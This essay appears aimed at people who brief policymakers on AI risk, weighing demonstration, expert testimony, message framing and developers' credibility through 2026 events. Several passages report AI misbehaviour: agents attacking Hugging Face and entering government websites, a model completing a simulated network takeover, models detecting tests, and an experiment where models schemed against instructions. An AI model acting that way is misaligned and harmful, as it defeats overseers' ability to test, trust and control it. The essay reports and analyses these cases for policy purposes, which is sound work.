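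Kim expected demonstration to work by making the article more credible, but readers did not find it significantly more credible. They did feel less strongly that the article was trying to manipulate them or make a decision for them. A sceptic may dislike being told to trust experts and be more willing to follow an explanation. Kim did not separately vary how pressured readers felt, so this may not have caused the difference.

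Other results complicate the case for demonstration. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and Liu, people with no trust in climate scientists found a message about scientific consensus more persuasive than an explanation of what causes climate change. Kim suggests that the explanation said too little about methods and that a single question measured trust too crudely. In the 1979 death penalty experiment, the details of methods that seemed to polarize students came with criticisms, whereas Kim's article about Miami contained none. An honest account of an AI test has to include the test's weaknesses, so it may give a hostile reader more to object to than Kim's article did.

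A testimonial briefing on the AI Security Institute's first test of Claude Mythos Preview would cite government experts who consider the model's cyber capabilities a serious advance. A demonstrative briefing would describe how the testers gave the model access to a simulated company network and told it to attack, and how it completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The demonstrative version is only slightly longer, and the official can ask about any part of it. Someone who distrusts the institute can also take the description to another specialist.

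Kim also varied whether the article named a human climate scientist or ChatGPT as its author. Readers rated the article 0.29 points less credible when ChatGPT was the named author, but they were not significantly less likely to agree with it.

Neither version of the article significantly changed support for climate policies. Kim attributes this to the articles not explaining how any policy would reduce the flooding. Similarly, a briefer who wants an official to consider a rule on AI will need evidence of the risk and evidence that the rule would work.

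### What a collective statement adds

Briefers cannot easily demonstrate a claim that nobody can test, such as the claim that AI could cause human extinction, so they depend on testimony, often from many experts at once. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that leading AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

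In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explains how the statement helps a messenger with little authority. She is a policy advisor at ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most powerful AI systems. If she tells a parliamentarian that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian will ask how, and she has to prove the claim herself. Showing the list of signatories first lets the parliamentarian see that Nobel laureates and leading researchers share the concern. The list also makes it harder to dismiss the warning as one company's sales talk, because many signatories do not run AI companies.

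However, the statement contains no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. It is strong evidence that many prominent people take the risk seriously, but it does little to establish how large the risk is. It also doesn't show how many experts would have refused to sign.

A survey can include people who are not worried about AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI with human-level intelligence would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That figure has the weaknesses of any forecast without a track record, but it gives an official a better idea of the range of opinion than a list of names does.

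The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on many risks and identifies where the evidence is weak, so readers can follow the reasoning without having to rely on the authors' reputations. Politicians can also cite it without appearing to side with a campaign. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, referred to the 2025 edition at the Munich Security Conference when he warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. An aide who passes on his warning should make clear that it was about how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is.

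### What disagreement does to the weight of a statement

The number of experts behind a claim matters less than whether they reached it independently and how many others disagree. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is serious, and each expert is three times as likely to call it serious when it is as when it isn't. Each expert who calls it minor is equally strong evidence that it isn't serious.

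| What the official hears from five experts | Belief that the risk is serious |
|---|---|
| All five call it serious, each for independent reasons | 98% |
| All five call it serious, relying on the same argument | 43% |
| Three call it serious and two call it minor, all independently | 43% |

A single expert's warning would also raise the belief to 43%. Five signatures that all depend on one argument should therefore have the same effect as one warning, and so should five independent opinions if three experts warn of the risk and two disagree. Real experts are only partly independent, because they read the same papers but also do some work of their own.

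Experts publicly disagree about extinction risk. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged people to concentrate on present dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a British House of Lords committee that took a similar view. The committee thought apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and did not want them to distract from more immediate problems, but it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

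Some of this disagreement is about which risk to address first rather than how large the risk is. Two experts may both put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, but one may want the government to act on it while the other thinks that bias in hiring software needs attention first. They would appear on opposite sides of a panel even though their estimates are the same. An official who hears two experts disagree should therefore ask each for a probability before concluding that the evidence is divided.

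Guo and colleagues' results suggest that mentioning the critics would not damage the message's credibility. Omitting them is risky, since a legislator can easily find the *Nature* editorial and will then wonder what else the briefer left out.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Some people who worry about extinction think it is the wrong risk to discuss with the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

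Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well and had the most consistent scores, while those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for this. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but the message test did not examine them. Trippenbach and colleagues also consider a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed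 cities. If familiarity matters this much, the AI cyberattacks of 2026 may have made loss of control easier to imagine than it was in October 2025. Reactions to the Hugging Face incident in the Engagious tests also suggest this.

The test also measured only which messages people preferred. It had no control group, and participants didn't have to write to their representatives. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 60 people in 100 to write, and one about extinction would persuade 55. The extinction message would lose most comparisons even though it worked nearly as well. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

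People who find extinction a weak reason to act may still believe the danger is real. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. If a briefer wants to inform people, a message may still succeed when they believe it but don't act on it.

The research comes from organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation. One of them, the Seismic Foundation, had already collected survey data in five countries that supported the same strategy. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But they argue for putting everyday harms first, and the result suited that argument.

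*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements, outlined a stronger test that would randomly assign people to different messages. The group's later trial, with 3,467 British adults, reportedly also found that messages about extinction did the least to make people willing to act, while those about environmental harms did the most and those about jobs did only moderately well. Extinction therefore came last in both countries, but the British result weakens the case for always starting with jobs.

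### Fear, hope and individual victims

Messages about the same risk can also differ in emotional tone. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first article focused on the dangers, the second emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

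The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% chose the highest of seven risk levels, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose the lowest level was about a third of the control group's. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Fear made people more likely to want regulation, and so did the belief that regulation would work, which the hopeful article encouraged. Readers also found the frightening article less credible. This fits Kim's suggestion that evidence about a danger may not affect opinions on policy unless people also learn what the policy would do.

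The student wrote the articles, so the articles may have differed in more than tone. The student also tested many outcomes without firm predictions. The results do not show which tone left readers with the most accurate view. The frightening article may have corrected an error if the control group underestimated the risk, but otherwise it may have created one. Having the largest effect is therefore not enough reason for a briefer to choose the frightening version.

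Stories about victims also call for caution. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about harm from AI increased concern, but stories with identifiable victims increased it significantly more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A statistic about 10,000 people describes more harm than a story about one of them, so an audience that reacts more strongly to the story is not responding to the amount of harm.

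### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

One objection to discussing extinction is that it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments in 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, a second saw headlines about its present harms, and a third saw headlines about its benefits. A control group saw none.

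The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, and in the first experiment they raised them slightly, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, people in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

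One exception came from the second experiment, where the headlines about catastrophe lowered people's rating of how significant present harms would be, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it and found a slight change in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. Overall, the evidence suggests that reading about extinction does not make the public care less about present harms.

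But policymakers can take both kinds of risk seriously and still give one less attention. If a legislative committee has ten hearing days and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, however worried its members are about bias. The House of Lords committee feared this kind of distraction, and an experiment on what people think after reading headlines cannot show whether it happens.

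### Choosing a frame for a policymaker

ControlAI takes almost the opposite position to Trippenbach and colleagues, and tells lawmakers plainly that AI could cause human extinction. García Martínez recalls being told that no lawmaker would support a statement in such strong terms, yet about one in three of the UK parliamentarians she met did. There is little other evidence about how policymakers respond to the extinction frame, but this comes from a campaign group's account of its own work. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they may have been more open to the subject than their colleagues, and no comparison group of similar lawmakers heard about jobs or children instead.

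The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different audiences. Participants in the message test judged single sentences about AI in an online survey and couldn't ask questions. García Martínez offered lawmakers 45 minutes for questions, so a lawmaker who found extinction far-fetched could ask how it would happen. The aims also differ. Trippenbach and colleagues want many people to put pressure on politicians, who could then support broad rules for reasons of their own, while a briefer has to give one politician an accurate idea of a particular risk.

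Research on the public therefore offers limited guidance for briefing policymakers. The closest experiment with politicians, in which Schiff and Schiff emailed US state legislators, did not include extinction risk.

Opening with a popular subject can also lead a policymaker to the wrong remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This may be true of some measures, such as independent testing. But a legislator worried about children may want age limits for chatbots, and one worried about jobs may want to fund retraining. Neither measure would stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

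A safer approach is to begin with the risk the evidence is about. A briefing on The Last Ones should open with attacks on company networks, because that is what the testers simulated. If the evidence bears on several risks, the briefer can start with the one the official is responsible for, such as attacks on hospitals for a health minister, as long as the link is real.

The risk of extinction belongs at the start of a briefing if the official has asked about it or if the briefing is about loss of control. In a briefing on a cyber test, the briefer could raise it near the end: "Many leading researchers also think that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but they disagree widely about how likely this is, and this test does not settle the question."

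## When the evidence comes from the developer

A briefer can choose who presents the evidence only if several people have it. For the newest AI models, often only the developer has it. The developer can test a model months before outsiders know it exists, and has records of how it trained the model, which tests went wrong and what customers do with the product. An official who ignored developers would miss much of the best evidence on AI risk.

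A developer can gain by making a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Exaggeration may advertise the product's power or help win rules that rivals find harder to meet. Understatement may avoid a delayed launch, a lawsuit or an expensive safeguard. One company can have all these interests at once, so an official can find a selfish motive for almost anything it publishes. Such a suspicion is useful only if it predicts something an honest company would be unlikely to do.

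### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in stages and published the full model in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Critics such as Casado count this as a false alarm, and some suspected a publicity stunt. But a company that did not know whether its model was dangerous could have done the same, so the episode is only weak evidence of bad faith. It is better evidence that OpenAI could not predict misuse well.

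By 2023 critics also worried about the rules developers were asking for. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models, which few companies could afford to build. In July Anthropic's Dario Amodei told senators, "Whatever we do, we have to do it fast", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI*. When executives briefed senators privately that September, SFist's *Tech Bigwigs Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman and Others Hold Private Meeting With Congress* (2023) compared them to foxes at a forum on henhouse safety. The warnings had little effect on legislation. Ten months after Altman's hearing, another witness from it complained in Schwartzreport's *How to Protect Americans From the Many Growing Threats of AI* (2024) that no major AI bill had reached the floor.

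In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Anthropic had just backed California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whereas a company pursuing regulatory capture would be expected to favour rules that weigh most on smaller rivals. The law may still burden Anthropic less than its large competitors, because Anthropic was already doing much of the work it requires. OpenAI's record doesn't fit the charge well either, since it opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

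The companies also want different rules. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes competing blueprints that differ on whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Gold and Wu reported that in September 2026 OpenAI supported Senate negotiations that Anthropic viewed sceptically. Critics of the talks feared that the industry would end up policing itself. Given these differences, it is hard to believe that developers are jointly frightening Congress into rules of their own design. More plausibly, each sincerely prefers the rules that happen to suit it.

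Claude Mythos Preview allowed a better test of whether developers exaggerate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was so good at hacking that only selected customers could use it. Outside testing supported the claim about its hacking ability. The AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated takeover of a company network. Anthropic's reasons for the limited release are harder to judge, because exclusivity can also attract customers.

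The announcement alarmed politicians who had been unreceptive to such warnings. At a House roundtable that month, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but that he wanted the government to fund safety research. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that officials were frightened but disagreed about what to do. In June, Trump signed an order suggesting that companies give the government 30 days to review new models before release.

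Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* observed that the worries Sacks once dismissed had spread to federal agencies and Trump's own officials. These officials had reasons to distrust Anthropic, but they did not have to take its word for what the model could do.

Developers may also play down risks to avoid costs. OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face attack and took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare access, though such lapses can come from incompetence as well as concealment. Developers have also lobbied for *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state AI laws. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* recounts that the Senate rejected one version 99 to 1 in 2025. A company can have a good reason to want one set of rules instead of fifty, so an official should check whether the federal rules it supports demand less than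 the state laws they would replace. By June 2026, OpenAI wanted Congress to build on existing state measures, including an Illinois law that Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* calls relatively strong.

### A researcher resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he added that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders have only his word for those private conversations,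 but if he is right, developers' public warnings understate what they believe, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

The next day, a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, supported him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning AI far more capable than people. The second statement is stronger evidence because Hubinger is in a good position to know whether a plan exists, and the admission embarrasses his employer. The 10% figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check.

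People may believe a departing employee more readily than a chief executive because the employee gains less from promoting the company. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argues that giving up money makes such a warning harder to dismiss. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too.

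His sacrifice makes it likely that he believes what he wrote, but he could still be wrong. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise on safety. He presented no new test results, and much of his warning was about what his colleagues believe. Others can check his claim that models can now detect when someone is testing them, and Bengio and colleagues had already reported that models were getting better at this.

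The number of people who could have resigned also matters. Suppose the leading developers employ 2,000 researchers. If the danger is small, each might still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting with a public warning in a given year, so at least one such resignation is 86% likely. If the danger is great and the chance is 1 in 200, at least one is almost certain. Hearing of a resignation is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the danger is great as if it is small. The number of resignations is more informative, because about two would be typical if the danger is small and about ten if it is great, as long as people are not resigning just because others did.

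### The chief executives call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes': Anthropic CEO's Push to 'Pace' AI Development* summarises his two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had greatly sped up progress, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed independent evaluators with deep access to each company, shared standards, and international cooperation on the most dangerous capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the idea.

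The agreement of four competitors is striking, but it does not amount to four independent findings, since three of them were responding to the same essay. Agreeing also required little of them, because a company that offers to slow down if its rivals do keeps its position relative to them. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that none of the supporters named a model it would delay as a result.

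Some critics on the left thought the real motive was money. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI's heavy spending could explain the call better than safety does. A joint slowdown would let both companies spend less without falling behind each other. This motive would be a reason to watch any agreement between them closely, especially since some House Democrats wanted to consider exempting developers from competition law so they could cooperate on safety. But it would not reduce the danger, and the cyberattacks Amodei cited had happened regardless of his motive.

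### How politicians responded

Some politicians treated the warnings as an admission. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping". Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, called them "a bright flashing red light" and argued that private companies should not steer the technology alone. *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva, quotes both men and describes a letter from a group of House Democrats who wanted the House to stay in session until it made progress on safeguards.

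Others accepted the danger but not Amodei's remedy. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said AI executives behave like "a priesthood speaking Latin". He wanted a ban on self-improving AI, and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law. He also asked Amodei for his "P(doom)", his estimated probability of disaster. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, asked whether Anthropic would certify that it could turn off its models, now and in the future. Lieu's question is the better one for an official to ask, because outsiders can test whether a shutdown works but can't check a probability of doom.

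ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump dismissed the calls for limits as a "conspiracy" and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging for regulation and compared their request to a Trojan horse. Senator Ted Cruz, like Sacks, shared posts that cast doubt on Coxon's independence. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) told Amodei to "shut up and dribble", a taunt usually aimed at athletes who talk about politics.

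Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, agreed that AI was serious but thought that the companies could slow down on their own. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). His response fairly challenges the executives' sincerity, but it doesn't answer their argument that a company that slows down alone loses its lead to a less careful rival. Johnson made much the same argument about countries when he said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

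Republicans did not all agree with Trump. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Senator Hawley was already investigating OpenAI. Senator Rick Scott of Florida seemed to doubt Congress more than the warnings. He asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing Congress's failures on election security and the budget.

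These reactions don't show whether sceptics distrusted the companies or disliked the conclusion. Trump sees AI as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market, so he has reasons to dislike that conclusion. But anyone could reasonably be suspicious when an industry asks to be regulated. It would help to know whether the same politicians believe developers who report good news. Anyone who trusts the companies to police themselves, but not to judge how dangerous their products are, should be able to explain why.

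Timing also explains some of the inaction. The House was about to leave for the election campaign, and WYSO reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber from January.

### Complaints about the messengers

In October, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing" comments. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reported that Moreno also accused him of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's first public share sale. A share sale gives a company reasons both to publicize risks and to play them down. Warnings may advertise the technology's power, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, but warnings may also scare investors.

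The complaints soon became more general. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported on 24 October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Even officials who favour AI wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products … safely" (quoted in Political Wire, *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability*, 2026). Lawmakers also complained that executives promise prosperity and predict catastrophe, sometimes at the same event. The two predictions are compatible, because a powerful technology could lead to either, but a listener may suspect that the speaker picks whichever suits the audience.

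Critics also said Anthropic had been slow to tell the government that its models had got into government websites, according to Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian summary of the Axios report. Anthropic replied that it had informed the White House as soon as its internal checks were complete. Anthropic had also proposed a bill that included preemption, which it had previously opposed, but said it would accept preemption only alongside strong national safety standards. Officials thought OpenAI's proposals were too vague and could be a way to restrain the states.

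Regulators had also noticed that both companies often released news on Friday nights and followed it with blog posts at the weekend. NDTV's *AI कंपनियों से अमेरिका परेशान, व्हाइट हाउस ने भेजा 'साइलेंट मैसेज'*, a Hindi summary, reports that they wondered whether this was a strategy or whether inexperienced staff did not understand how Washington works. The answer determines whether the timing counts against the companies' honesty or only their competence.

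If executives stopped talking about AI risk, officials would lose information and could no longer take a developer's silence as a good sign. Officials would do better to ask developers for fewer predictions and faster incident reports.

The Democrats won the November midterms and will control Congress from January 2027. By early December, according to the Associated Press, the leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models and mandatory incident reporting. Lawmakers had not agreed which of these to include in a final bill, or on preemption. Some sceptical Republicans might support new rules, but Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why he "cannot be trusted"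 and why Congress had to pass laws. Warren saw distrust of a technology company as a reason to regulate it, while Vance saw it as a reason to be wary of the regulation that companies wanted.

### Trust in the companies and support for rules

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A similar share had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

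Distrust of AI companies and distrust of government seem to be linked to opposite views on restricting AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. Support for restrictions was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among people who trusted the government more. Trust in government and a belief that AI is risky both predicted support for mild measures, such as slowing development, and for strong ones, such as bans.

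Research on other industries suggests that people who trust an industry tend to judge information about its companies favourably and see less need for government intervention. People who trusted the fuel industry, for instance, were less supportive of rules on petrol supply.

If the same people still hold these views, those most likely to believe a developer's warning about AI are the least likely to want the rules it asks for, and supporters of rules may doubt the warning. However, the survey measured general trust, not belief in warnings, and it can't show that trust causes opposition to rules. People who dislike regulation of any kind may also trust companies more. The survey was also done three years before the chief executives jointly called for a slowdown. A researcher could test the idea today by attributing the same warning to a developer or to a university, and comparing the responses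 of people who already trusted the companies with those of people who didn't.

More recent polls measure opinions of the technology. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". A poll cited in the October Axios report found that most Americans think AI does society more harm than good. Neither result shows how much people trust the companies. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they believe the developers' warnings, or because they think the developers are reckless.

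### Making a developer's evidence easier to believe

Officials and developers have several ways to make a developer's evidence more credible. Each addresses a different doubt.

| Remedy | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|
| Pausing work or withholding a model | Does the developer believe its own warning? |
| Raw data and access for outsiders | Do the results support the developer's conclusion? |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Has the developer left something out? |
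| External audits | Did the developer do what it promised? |
| Penalties for false statements | Is the developer lying about a definite fact? |
| Whistleblower protection | Do employees know of a problem that the company is hiding? |

If a developer makes a sacrifice to act on its own warning, that is evidence that the warning is sincere. Suppose an official thinks a developer that issues a warning is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing, and that sincere developers follow a warning with a long pause in development in 40% of cases, and bluffing ones in 10%. A pause then raises the chance that the developer is sincere from 50% to 80%. The absence of a pause lowers it only to 40%, because many sincere developers carry on for fear of falling behind.

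Real pauses are harder to interpret. Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It gave something up by doing this, but it still released new models that month. A company may also pause for other reasons, such as to repair a faulty test. Even a pause that requires a large sacrifice shows only that the developer is worried, not that the worry is justified.

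Raw data and access to the model let outsiders judge the evidence for themselves, so the developer's motives matter less, but outsiders need time and skill to do this. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had more records than three people could read, and OpenAI had chosen which dates the records covered. Some data also can't be made public because they contain trade secrets, customers' information or instructions for an attack. Most officials will therefore have to trust whoever reads the data on their behalf.

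Embedded evaluators work inside a company and see roughly what its staff see. Altman promised to match Amodei's plan and praised "independent evaluators with employee-like access". If such evaluators would notice a hidden result and could report it, a developer's silence becomes much more reassuring. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also shut them out, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from disclosing what they find. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may also come to see things as the staff do. An official should ask who can dismiss the evaluators and whether they can speak to the government without the company's permission.

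An external audit checks a company against a standard, such as its own safety policy. September's voluntary accord includes both internal and external auditors. An audit can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that those tests were good enough. Auditors will also have difficulty understanding why models do what they do. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits to be compulsory for the most advanced developers, told the Associated Press that this is getting harder.

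Auditors also have a reason to please whoever hires them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors whom the factories chose and paid to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. A government that makes AI audits compulsory could copy this design, although checking an auditor's findings about a model is much harder than repeating a pollution reading.

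Legal penalties make lying more expensive. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A penalty works best on a definite claim, such as the certificate Lieu asked for. It can do little about a forecast, since nobody can prove that Amodei did not believe his one-in-four estimate. It may also push companies towards vague language that no court could call false. The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

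Whistleblower protection encourages employees to reveal what their company would rather hide, but it also makes each warning somewhat less convincing because the employee risks less by speaking out. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. Without protection, an employee speaks out in 5% of cases where there is a problem and 0.5% of cases where there is none. With protection, the figures rise to 40% and 8%.

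| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if there is a problem | 5% | 40% |
| Belief in a problem after a warning | 71% | 56% |
| Belief in a problem after no warning | 19% | 14% |

In this example, protection is clearly worthwhile because it exposes eight times as many real problems and makes a lack of reports more reassuring. But it also produces more false alarms, so someone has to investigate the reports. An employee who can hand over test logs gives the investigator much more to check than one who, like Coxon, can mainly describe what colleagues fear.

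## Delivering the evidence and tracing whether it was used

Evidence from a developer, a whistleblower or an independent tester can reach policymakers through a private briefing, a hearing, a written comment or an official institute's report. The channel affects who hears the evidence, who can challenge it and whether anyone can later find out what happened to it.

| Channel | Who listens | What they can check | What record remains |
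|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | One policymaker or a few, often with an aide | Whatever they think to ask about | Usually only private notes |
| Hearing | Committee members, their staff, the press and opponents | Claims that members or rival witnesses challenge | A transcript and written statements |
| Written comment | An agency's specialists and lawyers, and perhaps a judge | Cited sources and attached data | The comment and, for a final rule, the agency's response |
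| Official institute report | Ministers, civil servants, journalists and other governments | Published methods and results, but seldom the raw data | A dated public document, but no list of who used it |

In a private briefing, a policymaker can admit ignorance without embarrassment. But nobody else is there to correct a mistake, and some groups get many more meetings than others. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites a count of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

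Written comments are the only one of the four channels that US law requires the recipient to answer. When a federal agency issues a final rule, it must respond to the significant comments on its proposal (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). The duty has exceptions, and agencies have used them often. In *Access Denied* (2025), Minovi and Choiniere found that 182 of the roughly 600 final rules issued by six science agencies in the Trump administration's first six months had skipped public comment. They write for an advocacy group that opposes the administration's changes, and some of those omissions may have been lawful. Agencies also don't have to respond to comments when they are only requesting information, as many have done on AI.

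After a private meeting, a briefer can leave a one-page note with the date and the source of each figure. The policymaker's staff can then check the figures, and everyone has a record of what the briefer claimed.

### ControlAI's briefings

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians for ControlAI, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also met with staff alone eight times.

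She began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to others without an introduction and followed up if they did not answer. Before a meeting, she read what the parliamentarian had said about AI in Parliament. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

The briefings relied heavily on named authorities, especially the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction. When someone suspected the company heads among them of exaggerating to attract investors, she pointed to the scientists who had also signed and to employees who had given up shares to speak out. She also presented press articles, an experiment in which AI models schemed against their instructions, and a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 79% of the British public supported creating an AI regulator.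 She then asked for introductions to colleagues and support for ControlAI's campaign.

García Martínez advises against dense technical detail because parliamentarians must be able to explain their position to others. She suggests memorable lines such as "AI is grown, not built". This advice makes a message easier to repeat, but a parliamentarian who remembers only the slogan could not say how likely the danger is or what evidence would change the estimate.

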